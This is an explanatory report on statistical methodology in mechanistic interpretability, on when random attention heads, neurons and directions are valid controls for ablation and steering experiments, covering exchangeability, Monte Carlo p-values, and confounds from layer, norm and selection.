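# Random heads, neurons and directions as controls: when they are comparable, how they are matched, and what matching leaves open

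## What is a random component meant to control for?

A language model is a neural network that learns millions or billions of numerical parameters during training, so its designers do not know in advance what each part does. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to find out. Much of its evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers switch off or alter one part of a network and record how its output changes. The change alone is hard to interpret because a network may get worse when it loses any part. Researchers therefore often repeat the intervention on randomly chosen parts, and call the original part special if intervening on it has a larger effect.

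In this report, a *component* is any part of a network that one can intervene on. The *candidate* is the component or set of components that a claim is about. A *decoy* is a randomly drawn component or set that undergoes the same intervention as the candidate and serves as its control. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* describes an early case, in which Nanda and Lieberum claimed that a small network trained to do modular addition computes its answers with a few "key frequencies". Removing those frequencies greatly increased the error, while removing other frequencies at random had no effect. Such comparisons are now standard advice. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), recommends ablating "random components of matched size" alongside the candidate and lists missing baselines among the field's common failings.

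### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, a list of some hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. After layer ℓ the stream is therefore a plain sum:

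stream after layer ℓ = token embedding + Σ (attention output of layer k + MLP output of layer k), for k = 1 to ℓ

A token starts as a vector called its embedding. Everything else is added to that vector, so we can ask what the network would have done without one term of the sum.

The attention output of a layer is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the positions available to it (it "attends" to those with large weights), forms a weighted average of vectors computed from them, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. The other half of a layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes every position separately. Each neuron in the MLP computes one number from the stream and adds its own fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the stream.

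Models have far more neurons than heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared five models, each with between 234 and 1,188 heads and whole MLP blocks combined, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers also study directions. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations, and the projection of the stream onto it measures how strongly the direction is present. Sparse autoencoders find many directions at once. They are small auxiliary networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few entries at a time. Each entry is a feature with its own direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes heads and neurons as coordinates of the architecture, and features as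 hypotheses about the variables that a model uses. This difference affects random draws because GPT-2 small has exactly 144 heads to draw from, while a space of activations contains infinitely many directions and the entries of a dictionary depend on how it was trained.

### Ablation and steering

Ablating a component means removing its contribution and measuring what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average, and resampling ablation replaces it with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. Redwood Research prefers resampling, arguing that people who call a component unimportant usually mean that it carries no information relevant to the task, not that the network would be unharmed by a zero output that did not occur in training.

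To steer a model, researchers usually add a vector to the residual stream, scaled by a strength they choose, and check whether behaviour changes as predicted. They often obtain the vector by subtracting the average activations on one kind of prompt from those on another, such as prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers. They can also steer attention heads by forcing them to attend to a chosen position. The control for a steering vector is usually a random vector of the same length. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five such vectors, with entries drawn from a Gaussian distribution.

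### One experiment from start to finish

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ran a small, fully documented version of the typical experiment to find which heads of GPT-2 small matter for continuing a repeated sequence. Each of 200 artificial prompts contained four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, so the correct next word was the fourth. Huang set aside half of the prompts and used the other half as the discovery set, zero-ablating each of the 144 heads in turn and recording how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. The five heads with the largest falls became the candidate.

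On the prompts set aside, ablating one of these five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats (natural-log units) on average, which amounts to cutting its probability by about a third. Huang then drew 1,000 random sets of five heads. Their effects averaged 0.029 nats, nine in ten fell between −0.033 and 0.113, and none reached 0.412. The Monte Carlo p-value, roughly the share of random sets with an effect at least as large as the candidate's, is therefore 0.001, the smallest that 1,000 draws can yield.

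Two details of the ablation affect how far Huang's result generalizes. Huang ablated the five heads in each set, candidate or decoy, one at a time and averaged the effects. Many other experiments remove the whole set at once, which can do more or less harm than the single removals would suggest. The software must also ablate the intended head. An existing implementation that Huang audited instead zeroed a slice of the attention block's output *after* the block had mixed its heads together. Its effects were almost uncorrelated with the correct ones (r = 0.057), and its top five heads included none of the correct top five. Decoys don't protect against this kind of mistake, because they undergo the same faulty intervention as the candidate.

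### What else could explain the gap?

Suppose that removing the candidate heads hurts the model's performance much more than removing randomly chosen ones. A sceptic who doubts that the candidate heads have anything to do with copying words could still argue that removing this much of the model would hurt anywhere, that any component in these layers matters, that large components always matter, or that the search would have found heads with a large effect anyway. Drawing the same number of components uniformly at random addresses only the first objection, and only partly.

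Li and Subramani warn that removing any set of components reduces a network's capacity, so some loss is to be expected even from irrelevant ones. The damage depends on which components are removed as well as how many. Li and Subramani test circuits, which are sets of components supposedly responsible for a task. In the model Llama-3.2-3B, whole MLP blocks make up about 4% of the available components but up to 41% of a circuit, so a uniform draw would replace most of those blocks with single heads. Li and Subramani avoid this by drawing decoys with the same mix of component types as the circuit. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) recounts how Michel and colleagues tested each of the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model, and found that most contributed very little. A random handful of heads from such a model consists mainly of ones it can spare, so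 removing the heads under study can easily do more damage than removing the random ones.

Four of Huang's five candidate heads are in the first two layers, where a disturbance passes through everything downstream. When Huang redrew the decoys from the candidate's own layers, their average effect rose from 0.029 to 0.051 nats. This understates the difference, because the original uniform draws could include the candidate heads themselves. Without those five, the average is about 0.015 nats (calculated from Huang's figures), so the other heads in the candidate's layers have roughly three times the effect of an ordinary head. The candidate still had a larger effect than all 1,000 layer-matched sets, so layer alone cannot explain its effect.

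Published controls differ in whether they match the layers that heads come from. *Thought Anchors* (2025) studied the heads with the most sharply peaked attention. These cluster in late layers, so the control used the same number of other heads from each layer as the studied set. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared its rankings with five random orderings of all heads. This matched the number of heads removed but not their layers, so any difference in results between a ranking and the random orderings may be due to differences between layers.

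A component's size can also confound the comparison. Removing a head that adds a long vector to the residual stream changes the stream a lot, whatever the vector was for, and matching the number of heads removed does not control for this. With a steering vector, researchers can rescale a random vector to the same length. Rescaling a random head's output would alter the head that the network has, so they have to find another head whose output is already about as large.

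The search still has to be accounted for, because any ranking of 144 heads has a top five, even if every difference between them is noise. Huang dealt with this by splitting the prompts. Noise in the discovery half would not repeat in the other half, and the two rankings agreed almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.974). Fresh data removes luck, but Huang still chose the heads *for* their large effects. There are about 481 million ways to pick five heads out of 144. If the ranking is stable, the top five must come out at or near the top of all those sets, and a thousand random draws will almost never contain a better one. The same would happen with any behaviour for which heads differ reliably, including one where they differ only because some sit in early layers or write longer vectors. The p-value of 0.001 is therefore good evidence that stable differences exist, but not evidence of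 what causes them.

### Has an effect, has more effect, has a specific effect

Reports of these experiments tend to run together three claims that need different evidence.

Testing whether the candidate *has an effect* means comparing the network with and without it, so decoys are not needed. Huang's average fall of 0.412 nats has a 95% confidence interval from 0.353 to 0.474. The interval excludes zero, which is enough to show an effect for this model, these prompts and this kind of ablation.

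A random component is used to test the claim that a chosen component has more effect than comparable ones. Whether that claim holds depends on which components count as comparable and on the intervention. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (Kadir and Sonntag, 2026) tested the same twelve sets of attention heads under two interventions, in models that read images as well as text. One intervention blocked the heads from attending to the image, and the other forced them to attend to a chosen part of it. Blocking two of the sets did 17 to 19 standard deviations more harm than blocking random sets from the same layers. When forced, none of the twelve moved the model's answers reliably better than random heads did.

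Showing that an effect is *specific to one task* requires a second task. Li and Subramani show that a circuit can matter more than random components without being very specific to its task. For most of their six tasks, removing the task's circuit of heads and MLP blocks lowered accuracy more than removing random components of the same number and type. But removing other tasks' circuits did nearly as much damage. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more when one method selected the components, and by 5.4 points more with another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLP blocks, which apparently matter for almost any task. A random control drawn from outside the circuit could not have revealed this, because it would have excluded those shared blocks.

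Random components can still help to judge specificity if they are also tested on both tasks. Huang subtracted each head's effect on simple sums from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the candidate and 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). In a larger rerun planned in advance, it shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). The sums are a weak contrast because GPT-2 small answered none of them correctly. In DistilGPT2, a smaller related model, the heads selected in that model did pass the test. In GPT-2 small, the candidate heads clearly matter more than others for copying, but the evidence that they matter for copying in particular is weak. The protocol of Barez and colleagues also separates these two questions, using random components to test whether a behaviour needs the candidate and a set of other behaviours to test specificity.

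The strength of a random control as evidence thus depends on the middle claim and on a condition statisticians call exchangeability, which random selection does not guarantee. Random selection ensures that nobody picked the controls to look weak, but it does not make them similar to a carefully chosen candidate. Any difference between the controls and the candidate could explain the gap in their results. Exchangeability would rule out these alternative explanations. For a head, a neuron or a direction, it requires that a random component differ from the candidate only in the property claimed.

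## When is a comparison with random components statistically valid?

Statisticians call a collection of random quantities exchangeable if their order carries no information. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define Z₁, …, Zₙ as exchangeable if, for every permutation σ of the indices,

(Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same joint distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)).

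Suppose an ablation experiment measures the candidate's effect, T₀, and the effects of B random components, T₁, …, T_B. The comparison requires these B + 1 numbers to be exchangeable if the claim about the candidate is false. Someone who saw the numbers without their labels would then have only a 1 in B + 1 chance of guessing which was the candidate's.

Exchangeable quantities need not be independent. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives the example of quantities that each add their own noise to one shared random term. Ablation effects often have this form, because researchers measure the candidate and the random components on the same prompts, and an unusually hard batch can raise all the effects together. This shared variation does not violate exchangeability. But exchangeable quantities must all have the same distribution, so two normal variables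 with different means are not exchangeable. If heads in early layers tend to have larger effects than heads in late layers, the effects of an early candidate and a late random head are not exchangeable, because the difference in layer alone gives them different distributions.

### From exchangeability to a p-value

Suppose that the B + 1 effects are exchangeable and that no two are equal. The candidate is then equally likely to have the largest effect, the second largest, and so on down to the smallest. Let k be the number of decoys whose effect is at least as large as the candidate's. Each value of k from 0 to B has probability 1/(B + 1), so the probability that k or fewer decoys reach the candidate is

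p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

This is the Monte Carlo p-value. With 19 decoys, a candidate with nothing special about it has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first, which gives p = 0.05. In general, the probability that such a candidate gets a p-value of α or less is at most α. Ties can only make the test more conservative, because k includes them. The argument doesn't require a normal distribution or a large number of decoys.

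The added 1 counts the candidate itself, which is one of the B + 1 effects in the ranking. Researchers sometimes leave it out and report k/B. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this produces too many false positives. With 1,000 draws and a threshold of 0.001, the true error rate is 2/1,001, about twice the nominal rate. The mistake matters more when a researcher tests many components. In the largest of Li and Subramani's models, testing each of 350,208 neurons against 1,000 decoys would give about 350 neurons a p-value of exactly zero even if no neuron were special, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them.

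The correct formula cannot give a p-value below 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random draws, so the number of draws limits how strict a test can be. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a steering vector with three families of random directions and required significance at the 0.01 level after correcting for the three comparisons. With 100 draws per family, the smallest possible corrected p-value would have been 3/101, or about 0.03, so no steering vector could have passed, however large its effect. The main experiment used 320 draws. For the 350,208 neurons, a simple correction (dividing the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests) would require about seven million draws per neuron.

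### Who drew the candidate?

The derivation above requires all B + 1 effects to be exchangeable. Drawing the decoys uniformly at random ensures this only for the B decoy effects, because the candidate came from a search, a hypothesis or an earlier paper.

In the classic tea-tasting experiment, a lady claims that she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. The experimenter prepares four cups each way and serves all eight in random order. There are 70 possible orders, so if she cannot tell the difference, she identifies every cup correctly with probability 1/70. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea and differences between permutation tests* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) points out that this holds even if she has a favourite pattern of answers, because the experimenter randomised the cups. The paper contrasts this with comparing the heights of 100 Englishmen and 100 Frenchmen.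 Nobody assigned the men a nationality at random, so that test requires the assumption that they are random samples from their populations.

A comparison with random components resembles the second case, but the assumption has less support. The network is fixed, and each head has one average effect on a given set of prompts. A researcher could reproduce the logic of the tea experiment only by choosing the candidate at random too, which would defeat the purpose of studying it. Otherwise, the researcher has to argue that, if the claim is false, the method that picked the candidate was no more likely than random selection to pick components with large effects.

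The test can reject only exchangeability, which is how *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (Ramdas, Barber and colleagues, 2022) defines the null hypothesis. A small p-value is evidence that the candidate is not a typical draw from the pool. Concluding "this is a copying head" also requires assuming that the candidate would have been a typical draw if it had nothing to do with copying. If that assumption is false, a researcher can correctly reject exchangeability and learn nothing about copying. The problem is familiar from regression, where, according to *Extending The Range of Application of Permutation Tests* (2010), permutation tests have had limited use because they are valid only if the observations are exchangeable under the null hypothesis.

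### An example with 144 heads

Suppose a model has 144 heads. The 24 heads in its early layers have a mean ablation effect of 0.10, with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.05. The other 120 have a mean of 0.01 and an SD of 0.02. A researcher's selection rule happens to pick five early heads, for reasons unrelated to what those heads do, and their mean effect is 0.10.

The mean over all 144 heads is (24 × 0.10 + 120 × 0.01)/144 = 0.025. The variance has two parts. Differences within the groups contribute 0.00075 and the difference between the groups contributes 0.001125, which gives a total of 0.001875 and an SD of 0.043. The average of five heads drawn without replacement has an SD of

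√(0.001875/5 × 139/143) = 0.019.

The average for the five early heads is therefore (0.10 − 0.025)/0.019, or about 3.9 SDs, above the mean for random sets of five. If the averages of random sets were normally distributed, about 4 sets in 100,000 would be that far above the mean. The actual proportion is higher because some random sets happen to contain three or four early heads. If the effects are roughly normal within each group, about 0.13% of random sets average 0.10 or more.

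Now draw the decoys from the early layers instead:

| Decoys drawn from | Mean of random fives | SD of random fives | Candidate's distance from the mean | Share of fives at or above 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all 144 heads | 0.025 | 0.019 | 3.9 SDs | about 0.13% |
| the 24 early heads | 0.100 | 0.020 | 0 SDs | about half |

The candidate is an ordinary set of early heads. It would have to average about 0.133 to reach the top 5% of sets of five early heads.

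Drawing more decoys does not help. In this example, the p-value would average about 0.011 with 100 uniform draws and 0.0023 with 1,000, and it would settle near 0.0013 with a million. More draws give a more precise estimate of the distribution of uniformly drawn sets of five, but that is the wrong distribution, so the researcher only becomes more confident in a false conclusion. In Huang's experiment, extra draws could not have added information about the network, because every random set was an average over the same 144 measurements.

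The same error would occur with almost any choice of five early heads. If many researchers each picked five at random and tested them against uniform decoys at the 5% level, about 97% would get a significant result, whereas a valid test would allow only 5%.

### Decoys that do too much damage

The wrong pool can also hide a real effect. Suppose that ablating five late heads in the same model has an average effect of 0.05. Random sets of five late heads average 0.01 with an SD of about 0.009, so the candidate set is about 4.5 SDs above comparable sets. But about 11% of sets of five drawn uniformly from all the model's heads reach 0.05, mostly because they contain one or two early heads. A researcher who used these sets as the control would report that the candidate set is no better than random.

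It takes only a few very damaging decoys to do this. Take another model with 144 heads, and suppose that removing any one of three heads wrecks the output, with an effect of 1.0. The candidate's five heads average 0.15, while the remaining 136 heads average 0.01 with an SD of 0.02. A random five contains at least one of the three damaging heads with probability

1 − (139 × 138 × 137)/(144 × 143 × 142) = 0.101.

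Any set of five that includes at least one of the three heads averages about 0.2 or more, which is higher than the candidate's score. The p-value therefore stays near 0.10 however many random sets the researcher draws. A comparison in standard deviations misleads in the same way. The three heads raise the SD of the random sets to 0.064, so the candidate is only 1.8 SDs above their mean. If the sets were drawn only from the 136 ordinary heads, the candidate would be more than 15 SDs above the mean.

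Discarding the decoys with the largest effects would be the wrong fix, because it would make the test easier to pass for every candidate, including worthless ones. A researcher can legitimately exclude the three heads only for reasons that do not depend on their measured effects, for example because they are in the first layer and the candidate is not.

### Exchangeability within groups

Even if early and late heads are not exchangeable with each other, early heads may be exchangeable among themselves. Let A be a list of attributes, such as layer and contribution norm (the length of the vector that a component adds to the residual stream). The effects are *conditionally exchangeable* given A if, with all components' attributes fixed, permuting the effects among components with the same attributes leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The p-value argument then still holds, provided that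 the decoys have the candidate's attributes. For a set of heads matched on layer, this means that each decoy set must have as many heads in each layer as the candidate set does. We discuss later how to match when exact matches are scarce.

It makes sense to match heads by layer first, because in a standard transformer all heads in a layer start from weights with the same random distribution, and the architecture treats them alike. Across training runs, head 3 of a given layer therefore has the same distribution of effects as head 7. A researcher who chose head 7 before training the model could regard the other heads in that layer as exchangeable with it. Heads in different layers have no such symmetry. Even within a layer, a researcher who picks a head because it stands out after training can't assume it is exchangeable with the others, since whatever made it stand out may also affect the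 outcome of the ablation.

Excluding the candidate's own components from the decoy sets can make the comparison invalid, even if the aim is to avoid contaminating the control, because it makes the candidate different from every decoy. Suppose one head out of 144 has a large effect, the others have almost none, and someone picks five heads at random as the candidate. The candidate contains the powerful head with probability 5/144, or about 3.5%. Whenever it does, no decoy can contain that head, so a test with 1,000 decoys gives the minimum p-value of about 0.001. A p-value that low should occur in at most about 1 in 1,000 experiments, but here it occurs in about 35.

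Ramdas and colleagues give a small example with four independent values from the same normal distribution, where the test statistic is the sum of the first two. If the only relabellings allowed, apart from the original order, exchange the whole first pair with the whole second pair, the usual formula returns a p-value of 1/3 half of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2014) gives the general requirement. The set of relabellings must form a group in the algebraic sense: it includes leaving everything in place, it includes a relabelling that undoes each one, and applying any two in succession gives a relabelling that is also in the set. Shuffling labels freely within each layer meets this requirement, but replacing every candidate head with a non-candidate does not, because doing so twice can bring back some of the candidate heads.

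Huang's uniform draws could include the candidate's own heads, but the layer-matched draws could not. In a small model, this overlap can shift the reference distribution considerably. In DistilGPT2, the uniform decoys averaged 0.080 nats and the layer-matched decoys 0.054. About half of the 0.080 comes from the candidate's own five heads being drawn (5 × 0.586/72 = 0.041, calculated from Huang's figures).

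Where the random components are drawn from can also change the result of a test. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) took four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers and tested whether removing each one did more harm than removing a random circuit of the same size. All four passed when the random circuits were drawn from outside the candidate circuit. When they were drawn from the whole network, the circuit for completing Python docstrings (descriptions of functions) failed. Drawing from outside the candidate is a reasonable way to test whether it matters more than the rest of the network, but it doesn't show how often a random circuit from the whole network would matter as much.

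### Selecting and testing on the same data

Even if all 144 heads were exchangeable, testing the five with the largest effects on the data used to pick them would not be valid. Exchangeability justifies the test for five heads chosen in advance, but picking heads by their effects makes the choice depend on the numbers being tested.

On the data used for the ranking, the top five of 144 components have the highest average of all 481,008,528 possible sets of five, barring ties. A random draw can match that average only by picking the same five, so with 1,000 draws the p-value will be 0.001 in all but about two experiments in a million. Even if the scores are pure noise, drawn independently from a normal distribution, the top five average about 2.2 SDs above the mean. The averages of random sets of five have an SD only 0.44 times as large, so the top five are almost 5 of these smaller SDs above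 a typical random set.

Splitting the prompts, as Huang did, makes the p-value valid again in this case, because if heads differ only by noise, those selected on one set of prompts are equivalent to a random draw on the other. Huang did not check whether other splits would have produced the same candidate heads.

Held-out data does not remove any advantage that the selection rule gives to large or early components. In the example above, the five early heads would average about 0.10 on every new batch of prompts, so they would look remarkable next to uniform decoys every time. Restricting the decoys to the same layers solves that problem, but another remains if the researcher selects heads by their effects. The null hypothesis is then that heads within a layer do not differ reliably. Few people believe that of a trained network, and rejecting it gives little evidence about any particular function.

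The test is more informative if the researcher picks the heads by something other than their ablation effect. Suppose a researcher scores each head by how strongly it attends to an earlier copy of the current word, and takes the five highest scorers as the candidate set. The null hypothesis can then be that, among heads in the same layer, this score is unrelated to the ablation effect. Ramdas and colleagues treat tests of independence this way: if two variables are unrelated, the values of one are exchangeable given the values of the other. Under this hypothesis, the candidate set's rank among layer-matched sets gives a valid p-value, and a small one is evidence that the attention pattern is associated with the ablation effect. The association might still arise because high-scoring heads also write longer vectors. Later sections discuss how large such a hidden difference would have to be,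 and designs that shuffle data labels instead of drawing other components.

### The rank as a description

A researcher can avoid most of these difficulties by claiming only to estimate what fraction of same-sized sets of heads have an effect at least as large as the candidate's, on given prompts and with a given kind of ablation. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small are a complete population, as are the 481 million sets of five heads. Random draws from the relevant population therefore estimate the fraction without any assumption about how the candidate was chosen.

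For this purpose k/B is the right quantity to report, with a margin of error. No test is being run here, so Phipson and Smyth's objection to estimating a p-value, that the error in the estimate makes the test invalid, does not apply. None of Huang's 1,000 uniformly drawn sets reached the candidate's effect, so with 95% confidence fewer than 0.3% of all sets of five heads do. This bound holds whether the candidate's five heads stand out because they copy words or because four of them are in the first two layers.

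Shi and colleagues turn this reading into a formal procedure. Their null hypothesis is that the candidate circuit beats no more than a chosen fraction of random circuits, which they set at 90%. They draw 100 random circuits, count how many the candidate beats, and apply a binomial test. The candidate has to beat at least 96 of the 100 to pass at the 5% level. Because the candidate stays fixed and only the random circuits vary, the test does not require the candidate to be exchangeable with them. A pass supports the claim that the circuit ranks above the 90th percentile, but not any particular explanation for that rank.

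A percentile depends on the population it is calculated from. Shi and colleagues built their random circuits by adding random paths from the network's input to its output until the circuit was large enough, and another way of generating circuits could give the same candidate a different rank. They also varied the size of the random circuits. Two circuits in GPT-2 small, one for identifying the recipient in a sentence and one for comparing years, reproduced the full model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The docstring circuit and a circuit for continuing repeated text, both from much smaller models, beat random circuits with 30%. In the invented model with 24 early heads, the same candidate is above the 99th percentile of all sets of five heads and at about the 50th percentile of sets of five early heads. Both figures are correct, but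 readers need to know which pool was used to interpret them.

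## How do heads, neurons and directions differ from one another?

To choose a pool of controls, a researcher needs to know which attributes of a component change the effect of ablating it, regardless of the component's function. A one-line approximation shows several of them.

Suppose that a component adds a vector c to the residual stream. Let g be the gradient of the loss (the model's prediction error) at that point, meaning the vector that gives the slope of the loss in each direction. If c is short, removing it changes the loss by about

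−g·c = −|g| × |c| × cos θ,

where |g| and |c| are the lengths of the two vectors and θ is the angle between them. If the component writes at several token positions, the effects at all of them add up.

Of the three factors, the angle bears most directly on specialisation. Suppose |g| is 0.2, and one head writes a vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.05 to g, while another writes a vector of length 1 with a cosine of −0.5. Removing either raises the loss by 0.1, but only the second head clearly writes in a direction that matters for the prediction. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, about one in six random vectors would have a cosine to g of at least 0.05 in absolute value. Length can be informative too, since a head that writes long vectors only when text repeats is plausibly specialised for repetition. But if a head writes long vectors on all text, its large effect on one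 task is little evidence that it is specialised for that task.

The formula applies to all three components, with a different c for each. For a neuron, c = a × w, where a is its activation and w its fixed output vector, so only the size and sign of c vary with the input. A head in GPT-2 small can write any vector in a 64-dimensional subspace, so the angle between its output and g can change from prompt to prompt. Ablating a direction v (a vector of length 1) removes the stream's projection onto it, c = (x·v)v, where x is the stream. That projection combines everything earlier layers have written along v.

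### The same operation can be a different dose

The approximation depends on how far the intervention moves the stream, and only zero ablation moves it by exactly −c. Mean ablation hardly moves the stream if a head writes nearly the same vector every time, even if that vector is long.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) put different kinds of ablation on a common scale in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They paired true statements with false ones and recorded a neuron's activation on each. On their scale, +1 is the neuron's normal activation on a statement, 0 is the midpoint of the pair's two activations, and −1 is its activation on the opposite statement. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on a true statement and 12 on its false partner. Setting it to 11 removes the information that distinguishes the two statements. Setting it to zero puts it at +11 on the scale for the true statement and −11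 for the false one, far outside its normal range. But if a neuron's activations are −1 and 1, zero is the midpoint. Zeroing a candidate and a decoy can therefore be a mild intervention on one and an extreme intervention on the other.

### Where the approximation fails

Attribution patching uses the approximation to estimate the effects of all components from one pass of gradients instead of intervening on each. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the leading error as ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the displacement and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. Doubling the length of δ doubles the estimate but quadruples this error, so the estimate is least reliable for components that write long vectors. Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost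 uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Most of the error therefore comes from how later layers respond, and inspecting the component alone will not reveal it. In an early test on connections between components, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak fit between the estimates and the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

*AtP* (2024) traces many false negatives to attention weights near 0 or 1, where a change in the underlying score barely moves the weight. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small weight α becomes large only once its score has risen by about log(1/α). For α = 0.01, that is a rise of 4.6, which brings the weight to about a half. The gradient at the starting point gives almost no indication of this increase.

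### Layer

A component's layer determines how many later blocks its output can affect. GPT-2 small has 24 blocks, an attention block and an MLP in each layer. A head in the first layer has 23 blocks after it, and a head in the last layer has only one. A neuron in the last MLP has none, so it can influence the output only directly. What a last-layer head writes at an earlier word cannot affect the prediction at the end of the prompt, because no later attention block can move it there.

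How much removing a contribution c affects later blocks depends on normalisation. The network normalises the stream before each block reads it, in the simplest version by rescaling the vector x to a fixed length. Removing c therefore changes the block's input by roughly |c|/|x|, counting only the part of c at right angles to x. A contribution of length 5 changes the input by up to 10% if the stream has length 50, but only by up to 1% if it has length 500. The stream usually gets longer from layer to layer as contributions accumulate, so a vector of a given length changes the next block's input more in an early layer than in a late one. The final normalisation divides all contributions by the same length, whichever layer they came from, so if an early head that writes short vectors has a large effect, that effect probably comes through the blocks in between.

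Later layers may also undo part of a contribution. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured the cosine between the outputs of neighbouring layers in seven model families. In five families it averaged about −0.2, and the opposition was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. If two neighbouring outputs are equally long, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Interventions showed that a layer adjusts this correction to the strength of the previous layer's output, so ablating something in the earlier layer should also remove some of the correction. The norm of a contribution where a component writes it can therefore overstate how much of it survives, by amounts that differ between layers. GPT-2 was one of the two families that didn't show the pattern, so a norm that predicts effects well in GPT-2 small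 may predict them less well in newer models.

Some researchers have restricted random ablations to particular layers. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied two types of heads that might let a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. Induction heads copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, whereas function-vector heads write a vector that encodes the task. Induction heads mostly sit in early-middle layers and function-vector heads slightly deeper. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads that were not also function-vector heads did about as much harm as ablating random heads from the whole network. Interpreting that result requires knowing how much harm random heads do at the same depth. Yin and Steinhardt also ablated random heads in one layer at a time, taking heads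 from other layers once they had ablated every head in the chosen one. Pythia 6.9B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so when 2% of heads (about 20) are ablated, all of them come from the chosen layer. When 20% (about 205) are ablated, 173 come from other layers, so the control hardly differs from a random draw across the whole network.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports that zeroing the MLP in a random control layer lowered accuracy more than zeroing the MLPs in the chosen layers. The study tested whether attention weights in Geneformer, an 18-layer transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, predict which genes respond when another gene is suppressed. The accuracy score was 0.704, where 0.5 is chance. Zeroing the MLP in layer 15, or the MLPs in layers 13 to 15, left the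 score at exactly 0.704. Zeroing the MLP in layer 8, the random control, lowered it by 0.005 (p < 0.0001).

Kendiukhov concludes that the signal is spread redundantly across the network, but a simpler explanation may be that the ablated layers come after the point where the score is measured. In the same study, 0.704 is the score of the attention weights in layer 13, the layer chosen in advance for the main analysis. If the ablation experiments read out the same weights, removing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 could not have changed the score, because each MLP follows the attention block of its own layer. Zeroing all 18 heads in layer 14 also left the score exactly unchanged, which fits this explanation well. Redundancy would more likely have left some small difference.

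### Norm and activation scale

It is tempting to measure a component's size by its weights or activations, because both are easy to look up. But neither is well defined on its own. A ReLU neuron with output vector w has the activation max(0, u·x + b). Multiply u and b by 10 and divide w by 10. The activation becomes ten times as large and the vector ten times as short, while the neuron's output stays the same for every input:

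max(0, 10u·x + 10b) × w/10 = max(0, u·x + b) × w.

Rescaling an attention head's weights can also leave its output unchanged. The value weights compute the vectors that the head averages, and the output weights transform the average, so multiplying the value weights by any nonzero number and dividing the output weights by the same number changes nothing downstream. This does not work exactly for GPT-2's neurons, because their activation function is curved near zero. Each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two computed numbers together, and one of them does not pass through the activation function, so researchers can rescale the weights that compute that number and divide the output weights to match.

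Ranking neurons by activation, or heads by the size of their output weights, can therefore give different orders in two networks that behave identically. Training with weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, limits this arbitrariness somewhat. It favours input and output weights of similar size, because for a fixed product of the two sizes, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. How closely the sizes match depends on the training recipe and may vary between layers.

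The contribution c does not change under any of these rescalings. A neuron with an activation of 40 and an output vector of length 0.05 contributes a vector of length 2, and so does a neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 1. The two neurons match on contribution norm but not on activation. Across models, the contribution norm has to be measured relative to the stream. If we multiplied the embeddings and everything that a transformer writes to the stream by 10, normalisation would cancel the factor at each block and the outputs would stay practically the same. Only the ratio of a contribution to the stream is comparable between such networks.

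### A few components have most of the effect

Component effects usually have a heavy tail, with most close to zero and a few very large. This can happen even if no component is specialised, because each effect is approximately a product of three factors, and products of varying quantities are more skewed than the quantities themselves. For example, if the longest contributions are ten times as long as typical ones and the steepest gradients are ten times as steep, a component with both has a hundred times the typical effect at the same angle.

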